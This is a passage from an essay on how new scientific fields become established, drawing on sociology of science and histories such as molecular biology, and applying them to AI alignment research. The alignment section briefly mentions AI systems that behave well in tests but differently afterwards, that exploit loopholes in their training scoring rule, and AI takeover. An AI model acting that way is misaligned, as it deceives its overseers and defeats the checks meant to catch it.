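# How New Scientific Fields Become Established, and What Their Histories Imply for AI Alignment Research

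## What makes a scientific field established?

A scientific field is a group of researchers who share a set of problems and follow one another's work. New fields often form when people from two or three older subjects find they are working on the same problems. Many stay small or fade, and a few grow into subjects in which students can take a degree. Molecular biology did so in the decades after the Second World War. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, attracted some of the best-known scientists of the same period but left few departments. Historians and sociologists of science have long tried to explain why some fields become established and others don't. The question now has practical importance because researchers and donors are trying to build a new field, AI alignment research, quickly.

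### Fields and disciplines

A discipline is a field that has its own departments, degrees and academic job market. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs writes in *In Defense of Disciplines* that a field becomes a discipline when many colleges and universities have a department that grants degrees in it. By that test, psychology and history are disciplines, while gerontology and demography are not. Astronomy does poorly by this test. In 2009, more than 850 American colleges and universities offered degrees in physics, but only 87 offered them in astronomy and another 32 in astrophysics. A university can do without an astronomy department much more easily than a physics department. Astronomy is one of the oldest sciences and is highly respected, so the number of departments is a poor guide to the quality of a field's work.

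Some writers use the two words interchangeably. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), for example, applies both to any cohesive community of researchers with a common subject. The distinction is useful here because a field may produce good research for decades before universities give it departments, if they ever do.

### What the founders of a field try to obtain

Roughly, they need four things: posts and departments, journals and societies, lasting funding, and shared standards.

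Posts come first because researchers need salaries. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, quotes the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley complaining in 1874 that no amount of skill in his subject would reliably earn "bread and cheese". A department helps because it has teaching posts to fill year after year. It trains PhD students, and departments of the same name at other universities hire them to teach the next generation. The social theorist Stephen Turner, whose account Jacobs builds on, calls this an internal labour market and compares disciplines to cartels because they shut out job-seekers with other degrees. A graduate in a field with no departments has to apply to a department in a neighbouring field and persuade its members that the work counts as, say, biology or economics. Turner thinks this is why interdisciplinary efforts so often fail.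 Jacobs adds that universities copy one another, so a field has a much better chance of becoming established if it is broad enough for nearly all of them to want a department.

Journals and societies matter most to researchers who have no colleagues in their specialty nearby. They find colleagues at a society's meetings, and a journal gives them expert referees and publications that a hiring committee can count. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) says that emerging disciplines usually mature once they have enough productive participants to warrant new societies, journals and departments.

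Money pays for equipment and for the years of work between an idea and a result, and it also draws researchers to a field. The sociologist Raymond Mack admitted in 1969 that social scientists tend to study whatever has funding, and gave medical sociology and poverty research as examples. According to *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint et al., 2012), early breakthroughs often bring in outside money, particularly in fields with commercial potential, and that money speeds up further advances. Funding also has to last. A PhD takes about as long as one or two ordinary grants, and a student who starts during the first grant needs some reason to expect a third.

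Shared standards are rules about when to believe a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls them epistemic norms. One example is that other researchers must be able to replicate a finding independently. In machine learning, public benchmarks provide some of these standards. Two groups that have never met can test their programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and compare scores. Much of the rest comes from common training. Turner points out that people who have learned a subject in fundamentally the same way can judge the quality of each other's work. Outsiders such as deans and foundation officers depend on that ability, because they cannot assess a paper in an unfamiliar specialty and need a specialist whose verdict most other specialists would share. Standards are probably the hardest of the four things to buy. A rich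 donor can endow a chair or start a journal within a year or two, but the researchers themselves have to agree on what counts as good work.

### Paradigms and normal science

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) gives the best-known account of how researchers reach such agreement. In 1958 Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, began a year at a research centre full of social scientists. He was struck by how much they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom argued about these questions, though he doubted that they had firmer answers.

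Kuhn explained the difference with what he called paradigms. In his original sense, a paradigm is a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Lavoisier's chemistry, that gives a community its model problems and solutions. It must be impressive enough to win a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. He also used the word more broadly, for the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares.

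Normal science is the work that researchers do within a paradigm without questioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares it to doing a crossword, in which the solver expects a fair chance of success that depends mainly on skill. The model achievement gives researchers new puzzles, ways of attacking them and a standard for judging the answers. Kuhn acknowledged that normal scientists rarely look for new theories and are often intolerant of other people's, but he thought this narrowness was worthwhile because it makes them study a small part of nature in a depth they would not otherwise reach.

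A pre-paradigmatic science has no shared paradigm, so researchers dispute its basic concepts and what would count as progress. Kuhn's best example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a secondary effect, a kind of mechanical rebound. A second group considered repulsion equally fundamental. Both had trouble explaining conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Kuhn argued that without a common starting point, writers in such a science rebuild the subject from its foundations, and their books respond to rival schools as much as they discuss nature.

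The fluid theory led several of its supporters to try to bottle the fluid. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than any other argument to win over the next generation, even though his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Electricians then stopped going over the fundamentals. They built specialised instruments, made more exact measurements, and increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the educated public.

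Kuhn qualified this picture in ways that matter for newer fields. In a 1969 postscript he conceded that the competing schools of an immature science also have paradigms. He now said that a science matures when its researchers acquire a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles and supplies clues to their solution. He had already observed that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually arrive with a group's first shared paradigm, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. Bioethics and biomedical engineering look more like those exceptions than like optics. Kuhn also limited the claim to the period before such institutions "acquired a prestige of their own". Since then, people have had reason to found a journal whether or not they share a paradigm. Alignment researchers, including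 the small research group Dovetail, often call their own field pre-paradigmatic, though others dispute the label.

### Self-sustaining fields

A field can collect some of these things and still collapse when one donor or one energetic founder leaves. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who compared the histories of ten technology fields, therefore asked when each became self-sustaining. They meant the point at which an academic field can attract the money and expertise it needs without depending on one small group of people or funders. Their definition has three core elements:

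- **Diverse funding:** researchers can expect consistent money from a variety of sources.
- **Many research groups:** numerous teams regularly apply for funds to work in the area.
- **A clear identity:** the researchers share goals and basic knowledge, and agree on the main problems.

Quantum computing became established quickly. In 1993 a few theorists were working on it with money meant for basic physics, and Snodin and Kinniment judge that there was too little research and funding for the field to sustain itself. Peter Shor then found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers efficiently. By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and calling for proposals, and experimenters had recently built the first quantum logic gate. Clean meat, which producers grow from animal cells, took far longer. By 2010 it had received plenty of publicity, but the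 Dutch government had cut its support and the field might still have faded. By 2013 it had start-ups, some thirty laboratories were reportedly working on it, and a hamburger tasting had been televised. These dates are judgement calls, usually made after ten to twenty hours of research on a field, and Snodin describes the judgement that clean meat was not yet established in 2010 as fairly borderline.

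None of the three elements in this definition requires a field to have its own departments, so a field can be self-sustaining well before it is a discipline, as quantum computing was in 1996.

A field can have a journal and a society and still not be self-sustaining. Phrenologists believed that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, and that bumps on the skull revealed each organ's size. They founded a society in Edinburgh in 1820 and a journal there in 1823. But the effort depended heavily on the lawyer George Combe and his circle, and it never gained a secure place in academia. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts refused to let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenology section. The journal closed in 1847.

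### Boundary work, and why establishment is not truth

Edinburgh's anatomists helped keep phrenologists out of science. Gieryn uses the dispute to illustrate what he calls boundary work, in which scientists define science by certain features in order to exclude someone else from it. The anatomists argued that phrenologists had religious and political ambitions, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe, a phrenologist, replied that the experts had already made up their minds, compared himself to Galileo, and told audiences to check the claims for themselves.

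The features of science that scientists emphasize can depend on who their rivals are. John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain, had to compete with both the clergy and the engineers. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since both descriptions were true of science. Much boundary work is more routine, as when universities teach chemistry but not alchemy, or editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. The founders of a new field usually face boundary work from established scientists, who question their credentials, and do it themselves when they decide whom to keep out.

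The outcome alone does not show whether the ideas were right. The anatomists had evidence on their side. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. The anatomists also had reputations and academic territory to protect, however, and a group with the same interests and worse evidence might have won too. Scientists later accepted some early phrenological ideas about the mind and brain, but not phrenology itself.

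A field is established when it has posts, money, institutions and agreement, but none of these shows that its claims are true. Eighteenth-century physicists accepted Newton's view that light consists of material particles, and looked for the pressure those particles should exert. Their successors taught in the nineteenth century that light was a wave, and in the twentieth that it consists of photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in others like particles. Optics had a generally accepted theory in all three centuries, even though the theory changed. A large field with many independent groups has more people who can catch a mistake, but they may still miss it.

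### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their designers and users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they want. The work is difficult partly because a capable system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Researchers therefore have to give evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent, which is harder than showing that a system can do something. The field developed mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* begins its history with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and later the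 Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a research centre on the subject in 2016, brought the problem into academia, where most researchers regarded it as fringe until recently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how web forums, career advice and prize competitions helped to spread the ideas. Much of the work now takes place in AI companies and non-profits.

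AI safety is a wider field than alignment. It also includes work on misuse, on robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs) and on testing what models can do. Navaie calls alignment a "core but not exhaustive component" of AI safety. The two share much of their history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda, including the problem of systems that find loopholes in the scoring rule that trains them. Researchers still dispute the boundaries of both fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on which topics belong to AI safety, and argue that it should include bias and privacy. Jha and colleagues find that "alignment" can mean reliable performance of a task, good effects on society, or preventing an AI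 takeover, and that progress on one can set back another. These disputes make alignment research hard to measure. Most available figures for people, papers and money cover AI safety as a whole, so they overstate the size of alignment research by an amount that depends on which work one counts as alignment.

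## What do sociologists think makes a new field succeed?

Sociologists have several explanations for why some fields grow while others with equally good ideas don't. Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins emphasised the academic job market, Nicholas Mullins the growth of small research groups, and Scott Frickel and Neil Gross scholars' organised campaigns for new ideas. They worked mostly from historical cases. Snodin and Kinniment's year-by-year records of their ten technology fields provide a rough check on some of these claims.

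### Physiologists in philosophy chairs

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology became established in Germany. They assumed that the ideas behind a new science are usually available in several countries long before anyone develops them. Growth begins, in their account, when someone sees the idea as the basis for a new kind of job as well as an interesting subject.

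German physiology expanded quickly in the mid-nineteenth century, but by the 1870s most of its chairs were filled, and an ambitious physiologist could wait many years for one. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific prestige. Physiologists who moved there lost some standing, and one way to limit the loss was to apply laboratory methods to philosophers' questions about the mind. Ben-David and Collins called this "role hybridization". Their main example was Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist who took a chair of philosophy at Zurich in 1874, moved to Leipzig a year later, and in 1879 founded the first psychological laboratory to operate continuously.

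The theory predicts that new sciences will appear where researchers leave a crowded, prestigious subject for a neighbouring one with more vacancies and less prestige. Where nobody has a reason to make that move, good ideas should lead to scattered publications but no discipline.

It is less clear how many cases the explanation fits. Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, thought it "most doubtful" that it applied to anyone except Wundt. Carl Stumpf, who ran the psychological institute in Berlin, moved in the opposite direction, training as a philosopher and taking up experiments later. Psychology also grew slowly in Germany, although Ben-David and Collins wrote that Wundt's laboratory marked its "take-off into sustained growth". Of the seventeen assistants Wundt had had by 1909, five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, and only three won permanent posts at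 other German-speaking universities. Stumpf's institute produced eleven psychologists in twenty-seven years, by Ash's count.

*The Origins of New Disciplines in Biology*, a much larger historical comparison from Linköping University, follows 22 research areas in the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century. Scientists and officials treated success in the academic job market as the main sign that an area had a future, so money and prestige went to the areas where competition for jobs was already most intense. This is compatible with Ben-David and Collins's explanation of why individuals leave crowded areas, but it suggests that those who leave often move to areas with less money, which may be part of the reason Wundt's assistants found so few German posts.

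### From loose network to specialty

Mullins was more interested in how researchers come to work together. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), he studied the phage group, scientists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria and helped create molecular biology. That same year, he and Belver Griffith argued more generally that small, coherent and consciously organised groups bring about scientific change. Mullins later applied his model to schools of thought in American sociology. He tracked four kinds of tie: who discussed current research with whom, who wrote papers together, who had taught whom, and who shared a laboratory.

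*Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) describes the four stages of Mullins's model. In the first, which Mullins called the normal stage, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in a new way, though they may never have spoken to each other. They have other commitments, and nobody is training groups of students in the new approach. The stage's name is confusing because it is closer to Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic science than to his normal science.

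The network stage begins when researchers, in twos and threes, start to discuss their work regularly and recruit one another. Mullins thought that a network would develop no further without some research success. After a success, members take on students and may publish a statement of what they intend to do and how. They become a cluster once they see themselves as a group, and by then outsiders often have a name for them. A cluster normally includes at least three researchers with PhDs and some graduate students, concentrated in one or a few institutions. It is still fragile because it depends on personal ties. It becomes a specialty when its students find posts elsewhere and institutions regularly train and hire people for jobs in the specialty. The members then lose much of their community spirit because they know only some of the others' work.

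Most groups never get that far. Mullins suggested that the most important factor was whether the scientists had a new theoretical orientation or were just moving from one research problem to the next. Groups also needed money, a place to train students, and a good organiser.

The model describes the stages of a field's development better than it explains why any field completes them. Harvey complains that Mullins never analysed how money and posts reach some scientists and not others, and that he supported the model with only a few unsystematic illustrations. Harvey also criticises the older research on "invisible colleges", the informal networks on which Mullins built his model, for assuming that such networks are natural and not explaining why they form. An observer could use the four stages to judge how far a field has developed, but would learn little about whether it will develop further.

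### Intellectual movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) borrows its approach from research on social movements. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Researchers who meet no resistance don't need a movement and can do ordinary science. Movements are temporary, and they are political because they seek a larger share of posts, money and attention.

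The theory consists of four propositions, each of which holds only if other things are equal:

1. A movement is more likely to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their subject.
2. It is more likely to succeed when circumstances give it access to jobs, funding, prestige and other key resources.
3. It is also more likely to succeed if its members have places where they can spend time with potential recruits.
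4. Success depends on presenting the movement's ideas in a way that appeals to the concerns of people already in the field.

Status matters at the start because breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, and eminent scholars have the freedom and resources to take that risk. Frickel and Gross think that well-connected younger scholars are almost as well placed to take it. One of their examples is the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons's theories led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations.

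A shortage of jobs breeds dissent, which helps a movement recruit, but the recruits must eventually find secure positions or the movement will fail. Less eminent members are important too, since they do much of the routine research and often organise conferences and edit journals. Movements recruit best in laboratories, at conferences and in departments, especially departments with graduate programmes. Members present the movement partly by telling its history, with founders and an origin story, and by explaining how it differs from its rivals.

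Little (2014), in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, objects that this is not really a general theory. He thinks Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder movements but say little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. The second proposition seems especially weak, since hardly anyone would expect a movement to do better without jobs or money. The first is more informative because it could be wrong. A series of successful movements started by obscure outsiders, with no help from anyone eminent, would count heavily against it.

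### Do ideas or organisation come first?

In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Frickel said that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" and that the ideas that succeed are those whose advocates build networks and alliances. He called the belief that the best new ideas drive science common but largely mistaken. His theory with Gross goes further and treats an idea's acceptance as the result of social processes, regardless of the idea's truth.

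Mullins gave ideas a larger role. He thought a group with no theoretical programme was unlikely to succeed, though a programme alone was not enough. Ben-David and Collins were closer to Frickel's view, because they believed the ideas for psychology had been available for decades and that career prospects determined when and where someone built a discipline on them.

All of them thought that a new field needs both promising ideas and jobs and organisation, but they disagreed about which is usually scarce. If promising ideas are common, jobs and organisation will determine which of them grow into fields. If they are rare, a field may not grow until someone finds one, as happened with quantum computing and Shor's algorithm. I don't think the answer is the same for all fields, and the theories may partly reflect the cases the sociologists knew best.

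Sociologists also disagree about who starts a new field. Ben-David and Collins think it is someone whose career is stuck, while Frickel and Gross think it is more often someone whose career is secure. Frickel and Gross also doubt that ambition alone explains why anyone takes the risk. Even Wundt may not have moved for career reasons alone. Ash cites the historian Kurt Danziger on other factors in Wundt's decision.

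More case studies are unlikely to settle these disputes. Frickel said in the interview that the method "does not produce generalizable knowledge" by design, because it describes a single instance in detail. He said case studies also reveal relatively little about wider political and institutional forces. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and kinds of university. He also wanted to know whether intellectual movements come in waves, as political protests do. For example, social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and universities created degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. But he had not yet found a systematic way to identify movements across many disciplines and long periods.

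### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Kinniment attempted a small comparison of this kind, though neither claimed to be an expert in the sociology of science. They had noticed that a history of a single field can be convincing but leave out something vital, such as slow progress in an older technology, because a famous advocate or a government programme makes a better story. They therefore listed 29 factors that might help a field and recorded whether each was present in each year of the field's history, from 1920 to 2020 for most fields.

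They judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits and clean meat. The two exceptions were atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme to repair the damage of ageing.

The eight successful fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to become self-sustaining, counting from the year in which someone first deliberately worked on the technology. The median is 18 years. Genetic circuits took 5 years. Clean meat took 63, partly because Snodin and Kinniment counted from the 1950s, when one man, Willem van Eelen, began working on it. The two other fields had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. Using a statistical method that allows for such unfinished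 cases, the mean for all ten fields is 31 years, compared with 23.5 for the eight successes alone.

Several factors were mostly absent twenty years before the fields became self-sustaining, but each was present in at least six of the eight by the time they did. One was what Snodin and Kinniment call risk-tolerant funding, meaning more than $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accept that the work may well fail. Others were practical designs, early prototypes, a high-profile paper, and a network of at least five or so researchers in regular contact. People also believed by then that the technology was possible and would matter, and some powerful people wanted it. In five of the eight fields, a relevant advance in fabrication came roughly ten to twenty-five years before the field became self-sustaining. The sociologists' theories give little weight to such tools. Ned Seeman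 worked on DNA nanotechnology for some twenty years before the tools for making and analysing DNA structures were good enough to attract many other groups.

Fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, particular interest from governments, competition between countries, widespread public awareness or an idea that easily captures the imagination. The result about advocates seems to conflict with Frickel and Gross's first proposition, but it doesn't refute it. That proposition concerns eminent scholars who rebel against the dominant ideas in a subject, and developing a new kind of battery may not require any rebellion.

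The total number of factors present predicted whether a field was self-sustaining better than most single factors did. Fields with fewer than 13 factors were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and those with 19 or more were very likely to be. Snodin takes this as a slight reason to doubt that any one kind of help is the key to establishing a field.

### How far to trust the study

For each field, the same person recorded the factors and chose the year in which the field became self-sustaining. Several years were often plausible, and a researcher who has just noted that four factors appeared in 1996 may be drawn to that year. Snodin checked for this and found that the number of factors was much more closely related to the chosen year than to the years on either side, which he considered a bit suspicious. The pattern could also arise because fields sometimes change suddenly, as clean meat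 did after its televised tasting. He also tried moving the dates at random, typically by up to about three years, and dropping three fields at a time. Neither change much affected the overall relationship between the number of factors and success.

Three of the factors are almost required by definition. A field can hardly sustain itself without available researchers, a network of five people and a funder willing to take a risk, so it is unsurprising that successful fields had them. It is still useful to know how early they appeared. In some fields, the risk-tolerant funding came more than ten years before the field could sustain itself.

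The sample is also very small. With 29 factors and only eight successful fields, some factors will seem important by chance, and with only two failed fields, anything they happened to share will look like a cause of failure. Both lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. This suggests that prototypes and opposition may matter, but Snodin points out that he and Kinniment probably knew about the two failed fields through the effective altruist, rationalist and futurist communities, which may be especially interested in ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. Opposition may also result from prominence, because it tended to appear as other factors accumulated.

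### The fields that left no history

Few studies cover failed fields, which is a problem for the whole subject. Historians write about molecular biology because it succeeded. A field that its founders abandoned after a few years may have left a few papers and perhaps some conference records, but nobody has much reason to look for them. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled, and harder to get data on them.

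This causes selection bias, which means that the cases available for study differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Suppose a hundred groups try to found a field, and eighty of them have an energetic leader. Ten groups succeed, eight of them with such a leader. A historian who studies only the ten successes will find energetic leaders in 80 per cent of them and may conclude that leadership explains their success. But 72 of the 90 failures, also 80 per cent, had energetic leaders. Leadership made no difference in this example, and the historian could not discover that by studying only the successes, however carefully.

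The bias can also affect how researchers describe a single field. Snodin and Kinniment often recorded a factor as absent if they found no evidence of it in their brief searches, so a well-documented field such as fusion power will seem to have had more advantages than an obscure one. Frickel and Gross deliberately included failed movements among their examples, which helps, but sociologists can only use failed movements that are fairly well known.

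Studying only successful fields can still show that a factor is unnecessary, because one field that became established without it is enough, provided the record is accurate. The finding that a field doesn't need prestigious advocates rests on this reasoning, though an advocate may still help a great deal, and Snodin suspects that some of the unnecessary factors are valuable but hard to obtain. Failed fields can show that a factor is not sufficient. Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS both had risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more without becoming self-sustaining.

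## What can a private patron do for a new field?

People who provide risk-tolerant funding can affect how a field develops, although such funding does not guarantee the field's success. A patron is a foundation, donor, company or agency that pays for research and can influence its direction. Historians have studied two groups of private patrons especially closely. From the 1930s, the Rockefeller Foundation helped start molecular biology by paying physicists and chemists to work on biological problems. From the 1970s, American companies and conservative foundations paid for the spread of law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules.

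### Why the Rockefeller Foundation chose biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities rarely paid for specific research projects because, as Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* (1976), the trustees feared seeming to dictate to scientists. They gave buildings and endowments to the best universities and let the universities decide how to use them. One Rockefeller board gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6 per cent of it went directly to research. By the middle of the decade, however, American universities had grown so much that a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer influence them all in this way and had to concentrate on fewer things. A reorganisation in 1928 committed the foundation to "the advancement of knowledge" and gave its officers far more say over which research to support.

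Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin with no training in biology, became director for the natural sciences in 1932. By his own account, he lacked the "creative spark" of a good researcher. The foundation's president, Max Mason, had been his teacher and co-author. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, says the two had often discussed what might happen if imaginative physical scientists turned their instruments on biology.

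Kohler says there was "nothing novel" in this idea. Geneticists in Thomas Hunt Morgan's school already expected the next big advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene, and physicists such as Niels Bohr were predicting a quantum revolution in biology. But Weaver, as an outsider, thought of biology as a set of large problems rather than a group of disciplines, and so did the trustees, who distrusted academic boundaries.

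The Depression also helped Weaver. Critics blamed the physical sciences for the slump, and some wanted a moratorium on research. Weaver told the trustees that people had learned to control inanimate forces but not themselves, and he offered them a "new science of Man". In his 1934 progress report, he asked whether genetics might make it possible to breed "superior men" and whether physiology could bring sex under rational control. Not every trustee was persuaded that research was the right response to the crisis. One wanted to spend a large part of the foundation's money on a study of crime.

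The programme's famous focus was partly an accident. Weaver's first plan, in 1932, also included earth science, psychology, statistics and the structure of matter. Mason cut most of these additions before the plan reached the trustees, who ended the few earth science grants in 1934. That left the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes". For about the first two years, Weaver presented this work to the trustees together with the medical division's programme in psychiatry, which had a more obvious social use. Kohler thinks this pairing was probably critical to Weaver's later freedom to support basic biology.

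### People, instruments and small grants

Weaver's division had roughly $2 million a year, which Rees says was a large share of all the research money available in the United States in 1932. Under a 1933 policy statement, his staff were to choose the field first and then look within it for "leading men and institutions". The policy also set aside a small sum for unforeseen opportunities.

The staff looked for researchers who already worked across disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. The Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the programme lists among the results the work of Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), on chemical bonds, and that of George Beadle and Edward Tatum on how genes govern metabolism. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, received support from 1937.

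Most of the grants were modest and went to a particular person or project. They helped biologists use new physical techniques, such as the ultracentrifuge, which spins solutions fast enough to separate large molecules, and X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal. One group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received four grants, totalling just over $11,000, to improve an instrument for analysing blood. In the Netherlands, the foundation paid the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver to run a joint group. At first Kluyver's biologists were lost in a physics laboratory and the physicists were just as unsure about the biology, but within a year or so they were working well together. Kluyver admitted that he had learned a lot from Ornstein's constant checking of his light sources.

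The foundation's leaders had doubted that anyone could manage so many small grants well. In a later article, which Rees quotes, Kohler argues that Weaver succeeded by choosing the areas of research and then leaving the scientists alone. Federal science agencies adopted much of this style after the war, although peer review gave their officials less discretion than Weaver had.

The field got its name five years after the programme began. The foundation's annual report for 1938 opened its natural science section with sixteen pages headed "Molecular Biology", and Rees thinks this was probably the first use of the term.

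By the 1950s government and industry were paying for molecular biology on a larger scale, and Weaver planned the foundation's exit. He urged it to move into agriculture, where plant breeders could use what the biologists had learned. The Archive Center gives the programme's dates as 1933 to 1951, but the foundation withdrew gradually, and the Dutch group had Rockefeller money until 1957. Rees puts the foundation's total funding for experimental biology at about $90 million between 1932 and Weaver's retirement in 1959.

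### Fifteen of eighteen laureates

In the late 1960s Beadle identified eighteen Nobel laureates from the years 1954 to 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. Weaver thought the timing mattered more than the number, because it meant that the foundation had not simply given money to people already famous for their prize-winning work.

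The timing is good evidence that Weaver and his staff could recognise talent early, but much weaker evidence that the prizes depended on their money. They were looking for leading scientists, and someone who impressed them in 1937 might have won a prize with another funder's help. The large private foundations were also the main patrons of American academic science before the war, so many of the best biologists would have had Rockefeller money at some point even if it had done nothing for their careers. On the other hand, a scientist whom the foundation turned down had few other funders to turn to.

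Beadle's count also leaves out the grantees who won nothing and the promising scientists who never got a grant. A fair test would compare people the foundation narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected. Rees doesn't report how much help each laureate received. Beadle was also hardly neutral, since he was one of the foundation's grantees and had shared a Nobel prize in 1958.

In 1967 Delbrück wrote to Weaver that without the foundation's support, which lasted until the mid-1940s, he would "hardly have been able" to make his contributions to biology. The claim is plausible, although he was writing to the man who had funded him and Rees concedes that such comments are hard to assess. A physicist who wanted to study biology in 1937 was an awkward candidate for most other funders, and a patron probably makes more difference to someone like that than to a chemist as well established as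 Pauling.

### How much did the foundation shape the field?

Lily Kay argues in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation did much more than pay for good people. In her account, the scientists at Caltech and their Rockefeller sponsors shared a vision of society and directed biology towards it. Their work in these decades, she says, laid the groundwork for genetic engineering and the human genome project. Weaver's talk of breeding superior people fits her argument. Kohler, in a 1991 book, gives more weight to how the foundation worked than to its ideology. He concludes that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines. If so, Weaver steered biology mainly through his choice of people.

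The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that her colleagues had exaggerated the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology. García Deister (2011) describes the dispute in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had sped up the use of physical techniques in the life sciences, which she called the "colonisation" of biology by physics. But she said that molecular biology emerged as a discipline in the 1960s. She denied that grants from the 1930s had contributed to it directly, since the war had intervened and governments had brought much university research into line with their own aims.

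Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst each published a reply. Yoxen thought the foundation had tried to choose biology's problems, experimental systems and methods. In his view, it organised grants around problems partly to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. Fuerst argued that physics had supplied many of the new field's problems as well as its techniques. Abir-Am answered that both had mistaken the foundation's philosophy, which she called a slightly old-fashioned positivism, for what its grants actually did.

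García Deister largely agrees with Abir-Am and extends her criticism to the operon, François Jacob and Jacques Monod's 1961 model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Historians often describe the operon as the solution to one of the fundamental problems the foundation set out to solve. García Deister thinks they are reading a later success back into the 1930s.

This dispute is partly about the difference between a field and a discipline. Weaver's grants could have helped create the field even if they did little to create the discipline. Abir-Am's objection concerns the discipline. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* cites her later work, along with Kohler's, when it describes how Weaver brought physicists, chemists and mathematicians into biology. It is harder to say whether he also determined which questions they asked. The records of individual projects suggest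 that the physicists did not simply take over. Kluyver was an active partner in the Dutch group, and a similar project in Chicago progressed more slowly whenever it had no biologist.

### Manne's courses and Olin's centres

Law and economics studies how legal rules affect behaviour, and usually judges them by their economic efficiency. In the law of negligence, for example, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 injury, the expected loss is $1,000, so a landowner who refuses to put up a $500 fence to prevent it is negligent. In criminal law, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught should exceed what the criminal stands to gain. A severe penalty can therefore make up for a low chance of detection.

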